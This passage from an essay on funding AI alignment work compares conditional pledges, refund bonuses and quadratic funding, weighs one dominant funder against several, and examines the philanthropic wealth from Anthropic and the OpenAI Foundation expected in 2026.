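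The organiser bears the risk that this reasoning is wrong. If one funder thinks the group is worthless, the organiser owes the other two $30,000. A new research group probably can't risk that much, but another donor could guarantee the bonuses, and that $30,000 guarantee might bring in $900,000. Tabarrok had in mind a business that could charge each funder almost $500,000 and keep the surplus, although he expected competition to bring the price down to cost.

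Pledging is dominant here only because the group needs every funder. With a fourth funder, as in the later version of the earlier example, funders are again tempted to free-ride. The bonus still rules out the outcome in which nobody pledges. But if reading the proposal costs nothing and all four leave the decision to chance, the group opens 61 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent with refunds alone. Even a $100,000 bonus raises this only to 67 per cent. In theory, then, the bonus works well when funders hold back because they expect others not to pledge, but it does little to reduce free-riding.

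The contract is weaker still when either of two donors could pay for everything, as Alice and Bob could. The organiser would have to invent a target. Suppose a $100,000 project is worth $200,000 to each of them, and the organiser promises to go ahead only if both pledge $50,000. If Bob refuses, Alice would rather pay the full $100,000 than lose the project, and the organiser would rather accept her money than cancel. Bob can foresee this, so he has good reason to refuse. Offering Alice a bonus doesn't remove that reason unless the organiser would really turn her money down.

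Tabarrok also considered an organiser who doesn't know what the project is worth to each person. If every value from zero to some maximum is equally likely, and the organiser chooses the terms that raise the most money, a large campaign fails about half the time, and the bonuses paid after failures use up most of the proceeds from successes. By his formula, 100 people who each value a project at between $0 and $100 would provide about $200 on average after bonuses, although the project is worth about $5,000 to them in total. With 10,000 people, the project is worth about $500,000 and they provide only $2,000. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* concludes that these contracts cannot raise much unless the organiser can find many people who value the project above some minimum. In another of Tabarrok's examples, 100 people's values cluster closely around the average, and the campaign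 succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time. The contract therefore suits funders with well-known priorities better than the general public.

### Refund bonuses in the laboratory

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested the idea on students at Purdue University. Groups of ten had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student privately learned how much the project was worth to her, between 20 and 100 experimental dollars, so on average a project was worth twice its cost to the group. Students could pledge as often as they liked and saw one another's pledges immediately, but could not withdraw them. Two projects with different terms ran at the same time.

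| Bonus if the campaign fails | Campaigns that succeeded | Average shortfall of failed campaigns | Average bonuses paid, all campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 | 0 |
| 20% of all pledges | 60.5% | 29 | 21 |
| 20% of pledges in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 | 13 |

Both bonuses raised the success rate, and the difference between their effects could be due to chance. In failed campaigns without a bonus, about 22 per cent of students gave nothing, compared with 8 per cent in failed campaigns with one.

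The early bonus also reduced waiting. After one minute, projects that offered it had raised 234 on average, compared with about 165 for the others. When pledges made at any time earned a bonus, many students waited until the last few seconds to pledge, and some campaigns failed because the final pledges left the total short of the target.

Whether a bonus pays for itself depends on its design. If each project had cost 273, leaving the organiser a margin of 27 on each success, the early bonus would have earned the organiser about 16 per campaign, compared with 15 for no bonus and only 3 for a bonus on all pledges.

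These conditions favoured the bonus because every project was worth funding and every student knew what each was worth to her. In *Signaling Quality* (2024), the same economists, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, consider donors who can't judge a project's quality. They argue that organisers of strong projects are more willing to offer a bonus because they are less likely to have to pay it. The offer can then be evidence of quality, which would help funders who worry that others have already rejected a project.

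A newer experiment gives more reason to think that bonuses reduce free-riding. In Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), a project could go ahead only if several owners agreed to sell their assets, and those who held out could earn more. By the second half of the sessions, a bonus had increased sales by 35 per cent and nearly doubled how often enough owners agreed. The effect was much larger than in the example of four funders, possibly because some groups without a bonus settle into an outcome where nobody expects the others to agree.

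### Trials with real donors

Dominant assurance contracts have had few real trials, and most have been tiny. Arjun Panickssery offered to review a book by Steven Pinker if ten people each sent him $20. If fewer did, he would refund each person's $20 and add a $5 bonus. Nine people paid, so he lost $45. He suspected that some had joined for the novelty or because they expected the campaign to fail. Refund bonuses in general also attract people who do not want the project, and only the risk of having to pay for it deters them.

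Panickssery thought the contracts could pay for summaries of long papers on AI risk. A writer who wanted $360 for six hours' work could ask 20 readers for $20 each.

Yaseen Mowzer had more success. He asked for $629 to spend a month building EnsureDone, a platform for dominant assurance contracts, and raised $2,172.67. He knew of four earlier attempts by other people, one of which had reached its target. His own campaign is weak evidence for using the contracts elsewhere, because it appealed to people who liked the idea. *Update 2 to Dominant Assurance Contract Platform* announced EnsureDone's launch with three projects.

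Manifund has also experimented with dominant assurance contracts, according to *Why self fund your regranting*, but its usual method is closer to a plain assurance contract. Projects on its site set a minimum, and offers of money stay pending until the total reaches it. Funders often aim for that minimum. One Manifund grantor recommended $1,500 to bring a project to build an AI-run company up to its minimum, deliberately leaving a small gap for others. In 2024 the AI researcher Neel Nanda brought a survey of AI safety research up to its $8,000 minimum. Open Philanthropy, which learned of the survey from a post about Manifund's projects, then planned to add $5,000.

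Some donors combine a condition with a match. In March 2026, the San Francisco workspace Mox, which houses many AI safety groups, was trying to raise $450,000. An anonymous donor offered to match gifts one for one, up to $100,000, but only if Mox raised at least $50,000, according to Manifund's *The Fox Says*. Under those terms, a $5,000 gift would release $50,000 in matching funds if Mox had already raised $45,000. If Mox had raised only $10,000, the same gift would release nothing until others gave another $35,000. The condition gives donors a reason to contribute when a campaign is close to its minimum, but little reason to give early.

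### Quadratic funding

An ordinary match adds the same amount to each dollar, whoever gives it. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed a formula that rewards projects with many supporters. If donors give *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project receives

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

and a matching pool pays the difference between this and the gifts. Four gifts of $100 yield (10 + 10 + 10 + 10)², or $1,600, so the pool adds $1,200. One gift of $400 yields $400, so the pool adds nothing.

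Buterin and colleagues show that under standard assumptions this formula gives each project the best possible amount of funding. Let *S* be the sum of the square roots of the donors' contributions. If a donor has given *c* dollars, her next dollar raises the project's income by *S*/√*c* dollars. She stops giving when that increase is worth one dollar to her, so one more dollar for the project must then be worth √*c*/*S* dollars to her. Across all donors, these amounts add up to one dollar. The project therefore grows until another dollar spent on it is worth one dollar to the donors combined, which is where they would stop if they decided jointly.

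In an earlier example, four donors with $20 each and different second choices gave their shared favourite only $4 each. With quadratic funding, each still gives $4, but the matching pool adds $48, so the favourite gets $64. If the pool had given the $48 outright, the donors would have moved all their own money to their second choices, leaving the favourite with $48. The matching formula keeps the donors giving to the favourite. It also produces the split they would have agreed on if they had divided the $128 together, with $64 for the favourite and $16 for each second choice.

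The pool pays three-quarters of the favourite's funding in this example, and the theory assumes that it can always pay whatever the formula requires. A real sponsor has a fixed budget, so it has to scale the matches down. Suppose the pool has $1,200 and two projects each receive four gifts of $100, so each gets a match of $600. If a fifth person gives $100 to the first project, its match rises to $750 and the other's falls to $450. Her gift doesn't increase the total matching money, and it takes $150 from the other project, which she may also like.

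Fake donors are a more serious threat. Someone who splits $400 among four accounts draws a $1,200 match, while a single $400 gift draws none. If she splits it among 100 accounts, the formula gives the project $40,000. Real people can collude to the same effect, for instance if a project's founder gives her friends money to donate.

Buterin and colleagues suggested variations to limit the cost and protect against collusion, and organisers of later rounds have added other defences. Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, ran a round in October 2025 with the donation platform Giveth. Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* says that donors had to pass an identity check and that the pool matched only gifts of more than $1. The organisers also used a version of the formula that reduces the match when the same groups of donors support the same projects. In the larger part of the round,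 no project could receive more than 5 per cent of the pool. Giveth then searched by hand for fake donors who had passed the checks, and found that excluding them made no practical difference.

Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective* reports $300,000 in matching money against $36,657 from 1,286 donors, so the sponsor still contributed about $8 for every dollar donated. The defences against collusion also hurt honest donors, because the formula can treat people who know each other and like the same projects as colluders. Many alignment donors fit that description.

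### Manifund's community round

In August 2024 Manifund ran a quadratic funding round for projects that serve the effective altruism community, including some in AI safety. An anonymous donor provided $200,000. Manifund's *EA Community Choice* explains that participants received $100 to $800 each to give away, depending on their roles in the community, and that the quadratic funding formula would then divide $100,000 among the projects they chose. Manifund suspected that local knowledge was being lost because a few large grantmakers made most of the decisions.

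More than 350 people registered interest in Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative, and the money for participants ran out. In *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative*, one participant describes sharing a $600 allocation with a partner who had applied too late to get one. They thought the round drew on community knowledge that usually goes unused.

Manifund paid 54 projects a total of $99,230 in matching money. Lightcone Infrastructure received $24,628. Act I, which studies how groups of AI models and people behave together, received $14,830, and two animal advocacy groups received $14,216 and $10,071. These four projects received 64 per cent of the money, while the median project received less than $500. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, received $1,501.

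The formula produces much of this concentration. If every gift is the same size, a project with ten times as many donors receives about a hundred times as much matching money. A formula that favours broad support can therefore leave little for useful projects with small audiences, such as most technical research.

Manifund's quadratic funding round did not test whether the mechanism reduces free-riding, because most participants were giving away money they could not keep. Manifund also suggested that participants reward projects for past help, and let them support their own projects if they disclosed it. A popular forum or venue could therefore do well whether or not it had a funding gap. The results are better evidence of what the community valued than of where another dollar would do the most good.

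### Which tools suit large donors?

The plain conditional pledge is the most useful of these tools for a handful of large funders. They can ask one another directly whether they will take part, so they rarely need a bonus to overcome pessimism about whether others will give. Jaan Tallinn made Lightcone Commons a conditional offer of this kind. The condition is most effective when the project can't start without everyone's money. If a lack of staff time is the obstacle, a bonus large enough to cover the cost of reading a proposal could still help.

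Quadratic funding does not suit donors of very different sizes. Suppose a foundation gives a project $1 million and 100 individuals give it $100 each. The formula would give the project $4 million in total, almost $3 million of it from the matching pool. One more gift of $100 would raise that total by about $40,000, which creates a strong incentive to invent donors. Large funders in regular contact could also easily increase one another's matches. A large donor should therefore supply the pool and leave the choices to small donors, as the anonymous sponsor did in Manifund's round.

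Refund bonuses are most promising for projects that need a definite sum from many small donors, such as a workshop or a short research project. A large funder could guarantee the bonuses without paying for the project. If 100 people each had to pledge $500, a 20 per cent bonus would cost the funder at most $9,900, if 99 pledged and one did not. A smaller bonus might not achieve much. In the Purdue experiment, 49 per cent of campaigns succeeded when the early bonus was 10 per cent, compared with 67 per cent when it was 20 per cent.

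## Is alignment better served by one dominant funder or several?

A few large funders who share information would probably serve alignment better than one, but ten who each acted alone could do worse. The field is already moving from one towards several. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each funder's share of the money, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the total. On Manifund's figures, this gives alignment the equivalent of slightly under two equal-sized funders in 2025 and about three in 2026. These numbers overstate the funders' independence, because some of Moskovitz's money appears under other funders' names.

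### The case for several

In July 2026 an adviser to major donors argued that two funders of Coefficient Giving's size would be better than one twice as big. He runs an advisory firm and manages a global health fund, so he could gain if donors spread their money more widely, a conflict of interest he acknowledged. He judges concentration by whether anyone could replace a group's main funder if that funder withdrew. He thinks nobody could replace Coefficient Giving for many of its grantees.

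Dependence on a funder affects a group long before the funder leaves. The adviser had sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. If a group drops an idea because it expects the funder to dislike it, the group never applies for the money, and the funder never learns that it discouraged the idea.

If a sole funder's staff undervalue a line of research, it will stay underfunded because nobody else has enough money to correct the mistake. The adviser thinks people in separate organisations will catch more of one another's errors than the same people would in one office. A single funder is also unlikely to handle every kind of grant well, since a $100 million grant and a $100,000 one need different deadlines, checks and tolerance of risk.

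Finally, the whole field suffers if a dominant funder loses its money or reputation. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund did great damage even though the fund was smaller than Open Philanthropy.

### What concentration saves

Several funders can accidentally pay for the same project unless they take the time to tell one another their plans. A sole funder avoids this risk without needing to coordinate with anyone.

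The larger saving is in assessors' time. Suppose a field has 50 grantmakers who each work 45 weeks a year, and a careful assessment takes two weeks. Together they can assess 1,125 proposals a year. If they are split evenly among five rival funders that all assess the same proposals, they can cover only 225, each assessed five times.

New funders may also hire their staff from existing ones. The OpenAI Foundation recruited Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on AI and disease, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. If a new alignment funder did the same, the field would gain a second institution but no more people to assess grants, and the new institution would probably make worse grants while it learned.

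*We need unhobbled donors* accepts that concentrated funding helps with coordination, credibility and efficiency, but concludes that it does more harm than good because a few cautious institutions leave so many good projects unfunded. That conclusion depends on how many of the projects these institutions turn down are good.

### The unilateralist's curse

The most serious objection to having many funders concerns harmful projects. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who can each carry out a plan alone. All want only the common good, but each misjudges the plan's value by a random amount. The plan goes ahead if even one person thinks it is worth doing, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic person's estimate.

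If each of *n* funders wrongly approves a harmful project with probability *p*, and they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one funds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

When *p* is 10 per cent, this chance is 10 per cent for one funder, 41 per cent for five and 65 per cent for ten.

But additional funders also support good projects that others have wrongly rejected. The table adds an invented assumption that each funder rejects 40 per cent of good projects.

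| Arrangement | Good projects funded | Harmful projects funded |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 60% | 10% |
| Three funders, any one can pay | 94% | 27% |
| Five funders, any one can pay | 99% | 41% |
| Ten funders, any one can pay | nearly 100% | 65% |
| Five funders, at least two must approve | 91% | 8% |
| Five funders, a majority must approve | 68% | 1% |

Suppose good and harmful projects are equally common, a harmful one does as much damage as a good one does good, and any funder can back a project alone. Three funders then do best, and ten do worse than one. After the first few funders, almost every good project already has a backer, so each new funder mainly adds another chance that a harmful project gets funded.

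Five funders who require two approvals do better than a sole funder on both counts, but the rule takes extra assessment time and works against unusual ideas. If each funder would approve a good but strange project only 20 per cent of the time, the project has a 67 per cent chance of being funded when any one of the five can pay for it, and a 26 per cent chance when two must approve. A second approval makes sense when a project could do real damage, for instance by representing the field badly to politicians. If the worst outcome is a dull research paper, one funder's mistake wastes little more than the grant money.

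#### Correlated judgement

Funders who read the same forums and consult the same experts will often make the same mistakes. Suppose that any one of five funders can fund a project alone, and that they share a single judgement half the time and judge independently the other half. Sharing a judgement half the time, rather than always judging independently, lowers the chance that they fund a harmful project from 41 to 25 per cent, but it also lowers the chance that they fund a good one from 99 to 79 per cent. If all five always agreed, they would be no more likely than a single funder to fund either kind of project.

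#### Sharing views

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position first share their evidence. If they still disagree, they can vote on the plan, or each can go ahead only if she thinks a majority would approve. They can also each set a higher bar for acting, which requires no discussion. In one version of the model, if only one person can act, she should proceed if she estimates the plan's value to be above zero. If four people can act, each should proceed only if her estimate exceeds zero by at least the size of a typical error.

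The reason resembles adverse selection. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* explains that a funder's decision matters only if nobody else pays for the project. That suggests the others disliked it, so she should sometimes decline to fund a project she likes. In the post's example, 15 people each judge plans correctly 75 per cent of the time, and good and harmful plans are equally likely. Those who like a plan should then go ahead only about 15 per cent of the time.

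On those numbers, private caution cuts the chance that a harmful plan goes ahead from 99 per cent, when everyone follows her own opinion, to 43 per cent, but the group also misses 18 per cent of good plans. A majority vote would get fewer than 2 per cent of either kind wrong, so funders would avoid far more mistakes by conferring than by being cautious privately. Cost-sharing rounds such as Lightcone Commons already let funders read one another's evaluations, although any of them can still pay for a project alone.

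#### Has acting alone usually been harmful?

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their advice, because people who defied their peers brought about much of what we now regard as progress. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that past societies strongly discouraged dissent, so the curse may have brought dissent closer to the right level.

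The same could be true of alignment. Some funders have avoided whole subjects to protect their reputations, and an extra funder willing to act alone may correct for that caution without making the field reckless.

A dominant funder doesn't reliably avoid harmful grants either. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* said that Coefficient Giving's past grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight. A sole funder also has no peer to talk it out of a mistake.

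Several funders can leave a good project underfunded when it needs money from more than one of them. A group that accepts no more than half its budget from any one funder needs at least two. If only two are large enough, and each independently approves 60 per cent of good projects, a group with a good project gets its full budget only 36 per cent of the time. More large funders would help such groups, because another could step in if one refused.

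### The money promised in 2026

The field may soon have several more large funders. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that it raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's founders, its employees and the company itself have all promised to give away shares. The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit parent, holds 26 per cent of OpenAI.

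| Source | What it has announced | Timing | Known about recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven founders | 80% of their shares, worth $112bn at the initial price | They may have to keep their shares for up to a year | Undecided |
| Anthropic's employees | An estimated $23bn in shares, plus about $53bn in company matching | Many cannot give most of their shares until spring 2027 | Each employee chooses |
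| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company, worth about $74bn on 23 November | No timetable | Possibly nonprofits, or direct payments to groups of people |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25bn | No deadline, but at least $1bn in 2026 | Several causes, including AI safety |

Almost none of this money has been given to alignment. Canelakes notes that Anthropic's share prospectus calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force. Employees may put their shares in donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on to charities.

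The Public Benefit Fund may never support much alignment research. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic says it will keep its AI safety research in-house because that work also has commercial value. The fund is for other kinds of giving, and Anthropic's main example is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

The company's giving so far follows the same pattern. Canelakes lists $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a programme that places early-career workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area. The grant closest to alignment is $40 million this year for Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Canelakes classes that money as policy spending, not charity.

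Estimates of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth vary widely. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, valued its stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion in May, while Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, put it at about $130 billion in October. The estimates differ because Ransohoff assumed the company was worth about $850 billion and Olson $500 billion.

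How much of this wealth reaches alignment depends on how fast its owners give it away and which causes they choose. Ransohoff estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together had about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away 10 per cent a year and 5 per cent of that went to alignment, the field would receive about $1.9 billion a year, roughly doubling its 2026 total. But the political theorist Rob Reich points out in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that wealthy people have tended to give only 1 to 1.5 per cent a year. At 1.5 per cent, alignment's 5 per cent share would be about $280 million a year.

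Reich also sees reasons for faster giving. People who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have little reason to build a foundation that lasts for a century.

### Can grantmakers keep up?

80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates that philanthropists had given less than $5 billion in total to AI safety by mid-2026, and suggests that the field could soon receive that much every year. On Ransohoff's figures, this would require about 14 per cent of the new giving to go to alignment and related work, which is a lot for one cause.

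Somebody would also have to decide where to send the money. Coefficient Giving's Luke Muehlhauser wrote in May that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. One commenter on his post put the number of full-time AI safety grantmakers at about 50. Distributing $5 billion a year would take 50 people who each directed $100 million, or about 170 who each directed $30 million.

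Muehlhauser's organisation often fills fewer posts than it planned, and he wrote that each unfilled post usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. The organisation can take on only so many beginners before it needs more experienced managers to supervise them.

Commenters doubted that assessment has to be so slow. One pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people temporarily and distributes millions of dollars after a month or two of work. Muehlhauser answered that most of his new staff's time would go into deciding what the field lacks and finding someone to build it, which takes far longer than judging applications. Coefficient Giving had closed one of its open calls for proposals to free staff for this work. Another commenter asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate grants less thoroughly. One of its employees had the impression that AI safety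 funders were already investigating grants less thoroughly than a year earlier.

The adviser who wants several large funders doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year. Coefficient Giving's AI safety work is already an exception, as it is on track to nearly triple in 2026. But that growth came from a donor whose priorities the staff had known for years. New donors with different views will need more of the staff's time.

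The shortage of grantmakers could concentrate decisions again even as the number of donors grows. Reich observes that rich people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid employing a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three unless they delegate to an organisation such as Coefficient Giving. *We need unhobbled donors* objects that such delegation averages out the differences that made the donors useful. A thousand Anthropic employees who follow the same three advisers add at most three separate judgements about what to fund.

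Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Asterisk that he expected new donors to defer to existing organisations like his on well under half of their money, partly because roughly half of it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation.

### Who pays for scrutiny of AI companies?

Alignment groups that test AI companies' models or campaign for laws to restrict those companies need money from people who do not profit from them. According to *We need unhobbled donors*, METR, which evaluates AI models, cannot accept money from the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns a large part of OpenAI and appoints its board, and the post predicts that it will avoid any work that could hurt the company's position.

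Anthropic's employees will decide separately where to donate, but they may still make similar choices. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that they share information, friends, advisers and a financial interest in the company, so their combined giving could favour work that suits it even if nobody intends this. The post also raises the objection that Anthropic employs thousands of people with varied opinions, and that employees of drug companies often donate to those companies' critics. The author considers the prediction testable, but the test will have to wait because most of the shares are not yet available to donate.

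A pledge to give shares away reduces this conflict of interest without removing it. If a new safety law cut Anthropic's share price by 5 per cent from its initial level, the founders' pledged shares would lose $5.6 billion in value. Even a founder who wanted nothing for herself might oppose the law because that money could have gone to charity. The Public Benefit Fund has a similar incentive, because Anthropic's board may give it another 2 per cent of the company each time the company's value rises by half.

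Alignment's largest donors also have a connection to Anthropic, since Moskovitz was an early investor. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit last year so that they would not profit personally. This addresses concerns about personal gain, but if the nonprofit still holds the shares, it will have more to give when Anthropic does well.

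Funders without AI shares are therefore especially valuable to evaluators and campaigners. A group that refuses money from AI wealth may have only a few large funders left, so the windfall could leave the groups that scrutinise AI companies as dependent on them as before. Government money can help, as in the British Alignment Project, although few governments will pay for campaigns to change their own laws.

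### When funders' assets fall together

Several funders protect a group only if they are unlikely to run short of money at the same time. Suppose a group's funders contribute equally and each has a 10 per cent chance of stopping its support in any given year.

| The group's funders | Chance of losing some money | Chance of losing all of it |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Four, with unrelated assets | 34% | 0.01% |
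| Four, all dependent on the same shares | 10% | 10% |

The average loss is 10 per cent of the budget in every case. With four unrelated funders, losses are more frequent but smaller, so a group can usually survive them. If all four funders get their money from Anthropic shares, the group is no safer than it would be with one.

An early estimate valued the Public Benefit Fund, employees' pledges and the company's matching at $156 billion, when the company's shares traded at about $95. By the close on 23 November, two trading days after the debut, the shares had fallen to $87.64 and the same commitments were worth $144 billion. The $12 billion difference is more than twice 80,000 Hours' estimate of all philanthropic giving to AI safety up to the middle of the year.

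TNW warns that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for scrutinising AI just as the need for scrutiny grew. Whether the need would grow depends on why the shares fell. If a serious accident caused the fall, alignment groups would have more work and less money to do it with. If AI progress had stalled, their work might be less urgent. A donor who thinks alignment will matter most when AI companies are booming has a reason to keep her shares, since they will be worth the most when donations are most useful.

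Grantees cannot easily plan around changes in share prices. When prices are high, funders could protect them by setting aside cash for several years of grants. Anthropic's founders and many of its employees cannot do this yet because they have to hold most of their shares.

### Have present donors held back?

The prospect of so much new money gives current donors two opposite incentives. They may be tempted to leave projects that can wait a year to richer donors. But if good projects will soon have plenty of money, current donors have less reason to save and more reason to spend now on work that cannot wait.

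The available evidence points to faster spending. Berger said in July that Coefficient Giving was trying to spend faster, partly because it expected a wave of new funding. It wanted to bridge the period before the money arrived and prepare the field to use it. Coefficient Giving also cited the prospect of more funding when it announced its $1 billion gift to GiveWell, though that money is for global health.

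This evidence covers only one funder, and no public record shows whether smaller donors have postponed gifts because they expect Anthropic's employees to pay. *We need unhobbled donors* repeats a report that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, gave away only about $30 million in 2025 from an endowment of several hundred million. It blames slow institutions and does not suggest that the institute was waiting for the windfall. The money that Muehlhauser described as unspent was held up by a lack of staff.

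The post urges individuals to give before the new funders arrive, and especially to start projects that those funders could later expand. It suggests that Anthropic employees borrow against their future giving. This would get money to new groups sooner, but an employee who borrowed before a fall in the share price could owe more than she had planned to give.

Anyone who waits may wait a long time, because employees' restrictions could last until May 2027 and the founders' until November 2027, and the new donors will still have to choose their grants after that.
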